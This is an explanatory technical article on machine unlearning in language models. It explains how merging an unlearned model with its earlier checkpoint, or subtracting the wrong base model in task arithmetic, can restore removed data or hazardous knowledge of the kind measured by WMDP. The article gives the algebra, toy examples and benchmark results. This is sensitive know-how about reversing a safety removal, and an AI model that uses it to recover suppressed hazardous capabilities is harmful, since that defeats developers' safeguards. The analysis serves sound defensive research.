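# How merging a model with an earlier checkpoint can undo unlearning

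## What are unlearning, checkpoints and model merging, and why do they meet?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data or knowledge. Model merging means combining the internal numbers of two or more trained models into a new model, without further training. Merging an unlearned model with a copy of the same model from before the unlearning can bring back part or all of what was removed.

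Unlearning and model merging both work on a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Llama-2-7B, a Meta language model used in many unlearning experiments, has about seven billion weights. Training adjusts them in small steps to lower a loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). A checkpoint is a file that holds all the weights at one moment. Fine-tuning is further training from a checkpoint, usually on a smaller, more specific dataset. It can add facts quickly. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for five passes over questions and answers about invented authors, and the overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 0.36 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1.

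Unlearning begins by dividing the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. A developer might want to remove data's influence because a person invokes a legal right to deletion, a publisher objects to copying, or the developer does not want the model to help with weapons. The weights before removal are the pre-removal checkpoint, written θ₀, and the weights after it are the unlearned model, θᵤ.

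The safest way to unlearn is to discard θ₀ and retrain on the retain set alone. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this exact unlearning and considers it too computationally demanding to be practical, especially when deletion requests keep arriving. Developers therefore use approximate methods, which modify θ₀. These methods are still judged against the retain-only model, the one exact unlearning would have produced. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as making a model behave like one that saw only the retain set, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses the same criterion. This comparison is practical in a benchmark because researchers can fine-tune the same base model twice, once with the forget set and once without.

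Under this standard, an unlearned model can still answer some questions correctly, because a retain-only model also guesses some answers right. The standard applies to behaviour, so an unlearned model can meet it by matching the retain-only model's answers while its weights, which merging operates on, remain close to θ₀.

### The main families of method

Gradient ascent changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, on the theory that this reverses the steps by which the model learned that data. But the loss has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show that the updates stay about as strong on examples the model can no longer reproduce, so the weights keep moving until the output turns to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference balances this by also lowering the loss on the retain set.

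Negative preference optimization (NPO) is adapted from methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it uses only the rejected answer, which here is the forget-set answer. Let r be the probability that the model now gives this answer, divided by the probability that θ₀ gave it. NPO minimizes the average of (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive setting. The gradient for each example is the one used in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely, which is why *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes NPO as a stabilized form of gradient ascent.

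Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer and train the model so that its activations there on forget-set text move towards a large vector in a fixed random direction, which later layers cannot use. A second loss term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model. They update only the chosen layer and the two before it, so most of the weights in θᵤ are identical to those in θ₀.

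*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) still sorts the main training-based methods this way, and also includes methods that prune or edit individual weights.

### What the benchmark scores mean

TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 authors invented with the help of GPT-4. Because the authors are fictitious, a model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors.

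Its central measurement is the truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several false variants of an answer, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true answer, after adjusting for length. For example, one of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction, and a false variant might say she writes romance. If the false answers average 0.05 and the true one gets 0.50, the ratio is 0.1, and the model has evidently retained the fact. If both are 0.20, the ratio is 1, and the model no longer gives the true answer a higher probability.

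Forget quality, the headline score, is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the distribution of these ratios across the forget set with the distribution for the retain-only model. Higher is better, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally taken as evidence that the two distributions differ. Scores span many orders of magnitude. A Llama-2-7B trained on all the authors, equivalent to a pre-removal checkpoint, scored about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 20-author forget set. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and differences are harder to detect on the two-author forget set because it has just 40 questions. Even on that set, none of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried scored above 0.05.

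The companion score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: three measures of answer quality, each taken on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. A harmonic mean is low if any one of its inputs is near zero. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) also takes the harmonic mean of forget quality and model utility, to reject models that have barely forgotten or have stopped working.

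MUSE uses real text. Its News part draws on BBC articles from after August 2023. Its Books part takes the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan encyclopedia about them as the retain set. Lee and colleagues measure verbatim memory by giving the model the opening of a passage and scoring how closely its continuation matches the original, and they measure knowledge by asking questions about the content. A third score, privacy leakage, shows whether an outsider could detect that the forget set was ever in the training data. It is 0 for the retain-only model. A strongly negative value means that the data still looks familiar to the model, and a strongly positive one that the model finds it abnormally strange, which also gives it away. These are some of their results on News:

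| Model | Verbatim text, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-removal checkpoint | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retain-only model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

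Gradient ascent gets its zeros because the model can no longer answer anything. NPO's row is more instructive because the articles' wording is almost gone, but most of their content remains. Privacy leakage has since turned out to be easier to control than these figures suggest. *GROM* (2026), which removes data without iterative training, reached −3.80 on the same News task.

WMDP, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, is a proxy for hazardous knowledge. It contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security (3,668 in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*), chosen to be close to dangerous information without containing it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and unlearning aims for that score when there is no retain-only model to compare against. RMU lowered the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 63.7%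 to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The effect was smaller when Chen and colleagues applied RMU to the larger Qwen2.5-14B, whose cybersecurity score fell from 58.3% to 47.9%, still far above chance.

### Merging as arithmetic

Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, defines merging as combining trained networks directly in weight space, with no additional training data and little or no optimization. If a given weight is 0.40 in one model and 0.60 in another, an equal merge sets it to 0.50, and the same sum repeats for every other weight. The result is one model that costs no more to run than either parent. For a pre-removal checkpoint and an unlearned model, the general form is

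(1 − w)θᵤ + wθ₀,

where the merge weight w is the old checkpoint's share. At w = 0 the result is the unlearned model, and at w = 1 it is the old one. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, evaluated models along exactly this line as a way of studying how unlearning proceeds. Other recipes add a task vector, the difference between two sets of weights, to a third model.

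Averaging two unrelated networks normally produces a model that doesn't work. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, identify a shared starting checkpoint as the most important condition for success, because models with a common ancestor tend to have linear mode connectivity, meaning that weighted averages of their parameters also work. An unlearned model is derived from its pre-removal checkpoint, so the two are promising candidates for a merge.

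Removed knowledge can also come back through relearning, which is better known than merging. Relearning takes further training, though the training data can be harmless. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned Qwen model on retain data alone, its cybersecurity score rose from 47.9% to 55.2%. Merging requires the old weights but no training or data.

### Why the old checkpoint matters to someone who already has it

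Anyone who can merge with θ₀ can also just run θ₀, so the merge gives them no knowledge they couldn't already get. Someone who only wants the removed material therefore has no need to merge, and no defence of θᵤ alone will stop them once θ₀ is in circulation. Old checkpoints often are in circulation. Zephyr-7B, for example, was openly downloadable before Li and colleagues removed anything from it. For closed models, they suggest that a provider serve the unlearned version to the public and keep the unrestricted one for vetted users such as virologists and security professionals. Both files would then stay with the provider.

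A merge could also undo unlearning by accident. Crisostomi reports that when fine-tuning for a specialty has weakened a model's general skills, practitioners commonly average the result with its base model to restore them. Unlearning causes the same kind of damage. In the News results above, gradient ascent with retain-set training cut the score on retained articles from 55.2 to 27.3, and Li and colleagues found that RMU greatly lowered scores on introductory virology and computer security, which they had hoped to preserve. An engineer who sees only that the new version is worse at virology would have reason to merge it with the previous one. But averaging can reverse the intended losses along with the unintended ones. Crisostomi's examples come from animal sound and robotics, so extending them to unlearned models is an inference, though a modest one. Merging is common enough that such accidents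 are plausible. Crisostomi estimates that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

A merged model can also be more useful than the old checkpoint. Suppose a developer removes knowledge about 20 invented authors from a model, then spends a year improving its reasoning and its command of other languages. The old checkpoint contains the knowledge about the authors but lacks the improvements. A successful merge could have both, much as (in Crisostomi's example) a model that codes and a model that speaks Japanese can be merged into one that codes in Japanese. For hazardous knowledge, this is probably the most serious concern. Li and colleagues caution that a high WMDP score does not by itself make a model dangerous, since the model may lack the reasoning ability to combine the facts it contains. Merging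 an old model that has the knowledge with a newer one that has the reasoning ability could create a danger that neither poses alone.

Merging can also make a removal record misleading. Suppose a developer receives a deletion request, unlearns the data, tests θᵤ against a retain-only model and files the result. A month later, another team averages θᵤ with an older checkpoint to recover some lost accuracy, and the company releases the average. The removal record is still accurate for θᵤ, but people outside the company are using the averaged model. Lee and colleagues read the European Union's data protection law as giving a developer 30 days to fulfil each request, so removals accumulate on a model that other teams may be changing at the same time. A single merge with a checkpoint that predates these removals could weaken all of them.

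## What does adding an old checkpoint do to the removal, step by step?

To see what a merge does to a removal, write the unlearned model as the old checkpoint plus a change. That change is the removal vector, u = θᵤ − θ₀, so θᵤ = θ₀ + u. Substituting this into the weighted average gives

(1 − w)θᵤ + wθ₀ = (1 − w)(θ₀ + u) + wθ₀ = θ₀ + (1 − w)u.

If the old checkpoint has merge weight w, the average keeps all of θ₀, because both models contain it. It keeps only a fraction 1 − w of the removal vector u, because the old checkpoint doesn't contain u. The merge therefore cancels a fraction w of the removal vector.

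Suppose a toy model has two weights, with original values θ₀ = (2, 1) and an unlearning update u = (−0.6, 0.2). The unlearned model is then (1.4, 1.2). Merging at w = 0.25 gives 0.75 × (1.4, 1.2) + 0.25 × (2, 1) = (1.55, 1.15). Unlearning lowered the first weight by 0.6, and the merge reverses a quarter of that, leaving the weight 0.45 below its original value. If unlearning didn't change a weight, its entry in u is zero and the merge doesn't change it either. RMU updates three layers, so merging a model unlearned with RMU changes only those three.

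By the same algebra, a merge weakens only the removals made after the old checkpoint was saved. Suppose a model has gone through three removals in turn, u₁, u₂ and u₃, and someone merges it with a checkpoint saved after the first. Both models contain u₁, so it survives in full, but u₂ and u₃ each lose the fraction w. Merging again with the same checkpoint shrinks them further, so two merges at w = 0.25 leave 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of each.

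### Task vectors

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) defined a task vector τ as a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Multiplying τ by a number λ and adding the result to the weights θ of any model with the same architecture gives θ + λτ. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing on held-out data.

Subtracting a task vector makes a model worse at the task. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic online comments, which made 57% of its outputs toxic. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. This reduced the original model's toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the effect depends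 on the vector's direction, not just its length.

Adding task vectors combines the skills of separately fine-tuned models. Across eight image-classification tasks, models built from two vectors kept on average 98.9% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and the best model built from all eight kept 91.2%.

Unlearning also changes weights by training, so u is a task vector whose task is forgetting, and subtracting it undoes the forgetting. The vector from the unlearned model back to the old checkpoint is θ₀ − θᵤ = −u. Adding a share λ of it to θᵤ gives

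θᵤ + λ(θ₀ − θᵤ) = (1 − λ)θᵤ + λθ₀,

which is the weighted average again, with λ in place of w.

The two operations have different effects once the unlearned model is trained further. Suppose later training adds improvements g, so that the current model is θᵤ + g. Averaging it with θ₀ gives θ₀ + (1 − w)(u + g), which weakens the improvements as much as the removal. Adding −λu instead gives θ₀ + (1 − λ)u + g, which weakens the removal but leaves g unchanged. At λ = 1, the result is θ₀ + g, the old checkpoint plus the later improvements.

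### Subtracting the wrong base model

Teams often have fine-tunes of the old checkpoint that they want to keep using. Suppose one team trained θ₀ to write better code before the removal. Its model is θ₀ + f, and the team now wants the coding skill in θᵤ.

If the team subtracts the fine-tune's true parent, θ₀, it gets f. Adding a share of this to the unlearned model gives θ₀ + u + λf, in which the removal vector is intact. But the team might subtract θᵤ, the company's current model, in the belief that it is the right base. The difference is then (θ₀ + f) − θᵤ = f − u, which contains the coding skill and also the reverse of the removal. Adding a share of it gives

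θᵤ + λ(f − u) = θ₀ + (1 − λ)u + λf.

The fraction λ of the removal is gone. With f = (0.1, 0.4), the toy model gives these results:

| Vector added to θᵤ | Share added | Resulting weights | Removal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀ − θᵤ (old checkpoint) | 0.25 | (1.55, 1.15) | 75% |
| f (fine-tune minus its true parent) | 0.5 | (1.45, 1.4) | 100% |
| f − u (same fine-tune minus θᵤ) | 0.5 | (1.75, 1.3) | 50% |

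With the wrong base and λ = 1, the output is θ₀ + f, the old coding model with no removal at all.

This mistake is easy to make because merging software typically takes one base model, subtracts it from every other model on the list, and adds the combined differences back to it. A team that wants to build on θᵤ will naturally enter θᵤ as the base. The correct base is θ₀, with both θᵤ and the coding model on the list and θᵤ at a weight of 1. Even then, a setting that makes the weights sum to one would bring the error back. If θᵤ and the coding model each get 0.5, the merge is θ₀ + 0.5u + 0.5f, the same (1.75, 1.3) as before.

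Checking Song and Zheng's condition that merged models share a starting checkpoint would not reveal the error, because these models meet it. The merged model would probably also do well in ordinary tests, since it gains coding ability and recovers some of the general skill that unlearning damaged. Borrowing vectors is also well established. Ilharco and colleagues searched a public repository for checkpoints compatible with their T5 language models, found 427, and raised average accuracy on four text tasks from 78.1% to 78.6% by adding the best ones.

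### Why a quarter of the weights need not mean a quarter of the knowledge

The fractions above describe weights, and a model's answers depend nonlinearly on its weights. Cancelling 25% of the removal vector can therefore restore much less or much more than 25% of the lost knowledge.

Suppose the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is an internal score that rises linearly with w, the old checkpoint's weight in the merge. If unlearning lowered s from 4 to −4, the probability fell from 98% to 2%. A merge at w = 0.25 raises s to −2 and the probability to 12%, restoring about a tenth of the loss. If unlearning lowered s only to −1, the probability fell to 27%. The same merge then raises s to 0.25 and the probability to 56%, restoring about two fifths of the loss. Unlearning is therefore easier to reverse when it leaves s just below 0 than when it leaves s far below 0.

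Real models are similarly uneven. When Cheng and Amiri moved from the original weights to the unlearned ones on MUSE, a model could behave much like the original for a large part of the path and forget strongly only in particular stretches. If such a stretch lies near θᵤ, a small w is enough to move the merged model out of it. The location of these stretches varies, so it has to be measured.

They also found that the model's ability to reproduce text word for word faded before its ability to answer questions about it. Merging in an old checkpoint reverses these changes in the opposite order, so factual knowledge should return before verbatim recall. An engineer who checks a merged model only for copied passages could miss facts that have already come back.

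### Checkpoints from before the data

Developers also keep checkpoints from before the model ever saw the forget set. These pre-exposure checkpoints are older than θ₀, but they do not contain the knowledge. Let θₚ be one of them, and let d be everything the model learned between θₚ and θ₀, so that θ₀ = θₚ + d. The two kinds of merge then come out differently:

- with the pre-removal checkpoint: θₚ + d + (1 − w)u
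- with the pre-exposure checkpoint: θₚ + (1 − w)(d + u)

Merging with θ₀ weakens only the removal and keeps what the model learned at full strength, whereas merging with θₚ weakens both, along with every other skill the model gained after θₚ. A pre-exposure checkpoint is therefore much less likely to bring the knowledge back. It still could if u hides the knowledge without reversing the training that taught it, because the merge might weaken u too much to hide the knowledge while the model still retains it.

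*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) uses a pre-exposure checkpoint in the removal itself. Its method shrinks what the model has learned and then refits the retain set. Together, these steps isolate what the model learned specifically from the forget set, without training on that set.

*Fuse to Forget* (2023) offers some experimental support. It averaged models that had learned different shortcuts (superficial cues that happen to predict the right answer). Averaging preserved what the models shared and tended to lose what only one of them had learned. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) studies the same distinction in image models. Neither θₚ nor a properly unlearned model has the forget-set knowledge, so their average should not have it either. But the tendency to lose unshared knowledge is also a reason to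 doubt that merging with θ₀ always restores it. If θᵤ had truly lost the knowledge, only θ₀ would have it, and averaging might lose it again.

### Model State Arithmetic

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use pre-exposure checkpoints to remove data by subtraction, a method they call Model State Arithmetic (MSA). They fine-tune θₚ on the forget set alone and subtract θₚ from the result, which gives a forget vector, a. If a retain set is available, they fine-tune θₚ on a sample of it the same size as the forget set and obtain a retain vector, b. The unlearned model is

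θᵤ = θ₀ − αa + βb,

where α and β are scaling factors that they tune on a small share of the evaluation questions. Releasing θₚ itself would be simpler, but it would discard everything else the model had learned since.

They argue that a vector computed from θ₀ is less accurate because θ₀ already knows the material, so further training on that material produces a change entangled with what the model already knows.

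OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the results on TOFU. It is given the unlearned model's answer to a question about a forgotten author and picks the closest match among the true answer, several false ones and a retain-only model's answer. The table shows how often GPT-4o did not pick the true answer, how often it picked the retain-only model's answer, and how often the unlearned model still answered questions about other authors acceptably. The unlearned model is Llama-3.2-1B, and the forget set covers 20 authors.

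| Model | True answer avoided | Retain-only answer matched | Other authors kept | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-removal checkpoint | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Retain-only model | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| MSA | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Task vector computed from θ₀ | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| NPO | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| RMU | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

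MSA's answers come closest to those of a model that never saw the data, though they match less than half the time. MSA also loses some knowledge of other authors. RMU scores better in three of the four columns, but it often refuses to answer questions about the forgotten authors, and a refusal can reveal that someone asked for their removal. The plain task vector removes knowledge of the 20 authors, along with more than half of the model's knowledge of the others.

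The pre-exposure checkpoint does not have to be recent. OLMo-2-7B, an open model, had trained on about 4 trillion tokens before it was trained on TOFU. A checkpoint from 3.7 trillion tokens matched the retain-only answers on 44% of questions, compared with 42% for the last checkpoint before TOFU. A checkpoint from 0.5 trillion tokens matched them on only 31%.

Whether a checkpoint was trained on the data to be forgotten matters more than how old it is. Rezaei and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of web text, and applied MSA with checkpoints from different stages. The instruction-following model from before TOFU gave a forget quality of 0.70. A checkpoint from after TOFU but before the web text, and nearer to the final model, gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. The gap was smaller on the other measures, with 0.45 against 0.37 for matching retain-only answers, and they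 consider forget quality a very sensitive measure. But the pattern held when they trained the model on TOFU twice. All three checkpoints that had been trained on TOFU gave a forget quality below 10⁻⁴, while the two from before that training gave 0.37 and 0.64.

A developer who keeps old checkpoints for removals therefore needs to know what data each had been trained on when it was saved. Mistaking a checkpoint saved after training on the removed data for one saved before it would make MSA work worse, and merging that checkpoint into the model could undo the removal.

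When unlearning works by subtraction, merging with θ₀ has the same effect as using smaller scaling factors. For an MSA model, the merge produces θ₀ − (1 − w)αa + (1 − w)βb. If the developer chose α = 1 by tuning, a merge at w = 0.25 reduces it to 0.75, a value the developer may already have tested and rejected. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the subtraction separately for each parameter, and its method overtakes training-based methods on TOFU as the task gets harder. A merge with θ₀ would weaken all of these edits by the same fraction.

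### When do task vectors add without interfering?

Adding a fine-tune with the correct base leaves u intact in the weights. Whether the model still behaves as if it had forgotten depends on whether f and u interfere.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define weight disentanglement, an exact condition for combining task vectors without interference. It assumes that no input belongs to more than one task. On an input from one task, a model with several task vectors must give the same output as a model with that task's vector alone. On an input from none of the tasks, it must behave like the original model. If an unlearned model met this condition, adding a coding vector would not change its answers about the forgotten authors. However, language tasks rarely have such separate inputs, since a user can ask for code that prints an author's biography.

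In CLIP, a model that links images and text, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the condition held best close to the original weights and broke down when they scaled the task vectors by more than 1. It was absent in networks with random weights, so pretraining creates it. *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (2023) traces the error in task arithmetic to a mismatch between the gradients of separately trained models and those of a jointly trained one. Crisostomi shows that the task vectors of short fine-tunes are close to a single step down the original model's gradient. Small, brief fine-tunes should therefore be safer to add than long ones.

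A right angle between two vectors may not be enough to ensure that they add without interference. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that if tasks rely on separate internal features, weight disentanglement follows, and so do right angles between certain weight vectors. Ilharco and colleagues suggested that right angles explain clean addition, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that they were speculating and never tested this as a condition. The angle is more useful for spotting a wrong base. In the toy model, f is almost at right angles to u (a cosine of 0.08), while f − u points largely against u (−0.83).

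The subject of the fine-tune also matters. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved for a one-layer transformer that subtracting a vector can remove one task and spare another if the tasks are unrelated or opposed. They ran experiments on classifying coloured digits as odd or even. When the two tasks were unrelated, subtraction cut accuracy on the unwanted task to 50%, no better than guessing, and kept the other at 95%. When the tasks relied on the same cues, the best setting was not to subtract, which left accuracy on the unwanted task at 91%. They also proved that adding vectors works well for tasks that support each other. By the same logic, a fine-tune on material close to the forget set could work against the removal even when the team subtracts the right base.

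Knowledge within a single training run can be just as hard to separate. In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) treat unlearning as the reverse of merging and look for the part of a task vector that belongs to the forget set. They caution that training on the forget and retain sets together does not produce the sum of two separate vectors. Their method can remove a whole class of images but not a random selection of records, because the random selection has no distinct pattern of activations to target.

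Interference can also depend on the prompt's format. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) added pairs of task vectors and compared the merged model's next-token probabilities with those expected if the effects simply added up. They expressed the discrepancy as a percentage of the merge's total effect. For vectors added to a coding vector in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the discrepancy was about 0.4% for a random direction, 2.5% for mathematics and 8.5% for safety training. On public coding prompts, it was 6.9 points larger for the safety pair than for the mathematics pair. This gap shrank to 0.3 points when they put the same prompts into the instruction template used in fine-tuning, and grew to 12.5 points in a chat template not used in fine-tuning. None of these vectors came from unlearning, but a team that adds f to an unlearned model should still test the forget set in several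 prompt formats, including ones that neither fine-tune used.

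## Why does the averaged model still work?

The algebra gives the merged model's weights, but that model may not work. Averaging the weights of two networks from separate training runs usually produces a model that fails, even if both networks are accurate and do the same job.

### How averaging can ruin two good networks

The main cause is that the units in a hidden layer can be in any order. For example, a tiny network might have one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight, replaces the product with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by an outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of the two units' results.

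| Network | Unit 1 (incoming, outgoing) | Unit 2 (incoming, outgoing) | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | −1, −2 | 6 | −6 |
| B | −1, −2 | 1, 2 | 6 | −6 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B both double their input and contain the same two units, but in opposite positions. Averaging combines each unit in A with the other unit in B, so the weights cancel and the output is always zero.

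This mismatch can arise in far more ways in larger networks. Crisostomi shows that reordering a layer's units, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of only 10 units has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and the counts for successive layers multiply. Two networks that start from different random weights generally end up with different orderings.

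Software can reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging, by comparing their weights or activations. The merged activations may still vary too little. If a unit's signal has a standard deviation of 1 in each network and the two signals have correlation r, their average has a standard deviation of √((1 + r)/2), which is 0.71 for unrelated signals and 0.995 at r = 0.98. This loss of variation can build up from layer to layer. Crisostomi reports that resetting the mean and spread of the activations greatly improves such merges.

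An unlearned model and its pre-removal checkpoint mostly avoid both problems. Each unit in θᵤ began as the unit in the same position in θ₀, and common unlearning methods barely change its weights. Chen and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights (the square root of the summed squared changes) for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU. The distance ranged from 0.57 for gradient difference to 0.88 for gradient ascent, with NPO and RMU in between. Across roughly a billion weights, this means a typical change of about 0.00002 per weight. Pruning methods, which set chosen weights to zero, moved the same model by 81 to 121.

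### Loss along a straight line

Matching units make a good average possible, but the result still depends on how the loss behaves between the two models. If the loss curves upwards all along the straight line from one to the other, like a cross-section of a bowl, then

L((1 − w)θᵤ + wθ₀) ≤ (1 − w)L(θᵤ) + wL(θ₀).

If the loss is bowl-shaped along the straight line between the two parents' weights, the merged model's loss is no higher than the weighted average of theirs. For the merged model to be worse than both parents, the loss must curve downwards somewhere along that line. A small update is less likely than a large one to create such a hump, because the curvature has less distance over which to change. Crisostomi describes an early experiment in which Goodfellow and colleagues measured the loss along the line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights and found that it was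 roughly bowl-shaped.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the height of such humps. They took the highest error on the line between two networks and subtracted the average error of the endpoints. Written with losses, for an unlearned model and its old checkpoint, this gives the loss barrier:

B = max L((1 − w)θᵤ + wθ₀) − ½[L(θᵤ) + L(θ₀)],

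where the maximum is over all w from 0 to 1. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is about zero ("mode" here means a low-loss solution that training has found). If the losses at w = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 1.2, 2.0 and 1.0, the barrier is 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9. Three points can miss the true peak, so Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced mixes. They treated a rise of less than 2% in error as no barrier.

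The rule applies only to the straight line between two networks, where an ordinary weighted average always lies. Many pairs with a barrier on that line are also connected by a curved path of low loss, but finding that path requires further optimization.

### How much training must the two models share?

Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for some number of steps, then made two copies. They finished training each copy on the same data, but in a different random order and with different random alterations to the images. Then they tested mixes of the two.

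Starting from the same random weights was not enough to prevent a barrier. When they made the copies before any training, the error between the finished copies still rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest. The barrier disappeared when they made the copies later, after 1.5% and 3% of the training run for two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and after 16% and 20% for two larger networks on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection.

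In two networks, Frankle and colleagues found that what the copies learned together before the split mattered more than how long they then trained apart. Copies made later had less time to drift apart, which might have explained their lower barriers, so the researchers gave every copy a full-length training run after the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from before.

θᵤ shares the whole of θ₀'s training, so this is a good reason to expect the two to connect. It isn't proof, however. Frankle's copies were both learning the same task, whereas unlearning deliberately worsens the model on some of the data.

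### Why one curve is not enough

A merge usefully reverses unlearning only if performance on the retain set holds while performance on the forget set rises. These invented losses illustrate the difference (a lower loss means that the model knows the material better):

| Loss measured | w = 0 (unlearned) | w = 0.5 | w = 1 (old checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set, no hump | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
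| Retain set, with a hump | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Forget set | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

With the first retain curve, the halfway merge is slightly better than the unlearned model on ordinary material and has recovered much of what unlearning removed. With the second curve, the forget-set loss falls just as far, but the merged model is worse than both the unlearned model and the earlier checkpoint at everything else, so an engineer would probably discard it.

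The barrier formula is suitable for the retain set but misleading for the forget set. Applied to the forget-set losses above, it gives a barrier of 5.0 − 2.75 = 2.25, although the loss falls steadily. The 2.25 comes entirely from the gap between the endpoints' losses, which unlearning is meant to create. Crisostomi's definition avoids this by requiring endpoints with similar losses. For the forget set, it is better to look at the loss curve itself.

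If retain performance holds along the whole line, some merged model must both work and recover the forgotten knowledge. The line ends at θ₀, which has the knowledge, and the loss changes continuously with the weights, so the forget-set loss must start to fall before the line reaches θ₀. But it could stay high for most of the line, and then merging in a small share of the old checkpoint would restore little of the knowledge.

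### Straight paths in an image classifier

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested these paths directly. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, and then tried to make it unlearn 500 airplane pictures, a tenth of that class. They chose atypical pictures because a classifier can recognize an ordinary airplane without having seen that particular picture, which would make successful unlearning hard to detect. A model retrained from scratch without the 500 pictures classified just under half of them correctly.

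Many approximate methods reached a similar score. One of them, SCRUB, pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on forget-set pictures and keeps them close on retained pictures. But when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned the SCRUB model on retained pictures alone, its accuracy on the forget-set pictures rose to nearly 100%. They suspected that the unlearned model had not moved far enough from the original.

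The researchers mixed the original model with each unlearned model in varying proportions and measured accuracy on the retain set, the forget set and separate test pictures. They found no barrier between the original and the SCRUB model. Since the original had trained on the removed pictures, merging the two can recover what it learned from them without badly damaging the classifier.

They did find a barrier between the original model and the one retrained from scratch, even though both runs began from the same initial weights. This fits what Frankle and colleagues observed when they split networks before training. Retraining from scratch therefore gives some accidental protection, because a plain average with the old model would be poor at everything. A determined person could try to realign the units first, but a team merging models for convenience probably wouldn't.

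This protection may not extend to the retain-only models in language benchmarks. These models start from the same pretrained model as the pre-removal checkpoint and share nearly all its training, so the two probably connect. This matters when the retain-only model serves as a control.

Two approximate methods also produced a barrier. One, called Catastrophic Forgetting, trains further on the retain set while steadily shrinking the weights. The other, L1 Sparse, uses a penalty that drives many weights towards zero. Both constrain the weights directly, whereas SCRUB constrains only the outputs. The added separation seems to come with lower accuracy on test pictures. After one pass through the retain set, the Catastrophic Forgetting model was 93.8% accurate on test pictures but still classified every removed picture correctly. After 100 passes, its accuracy was 88.2% on test pictures and 41.8%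 on the removed ones.

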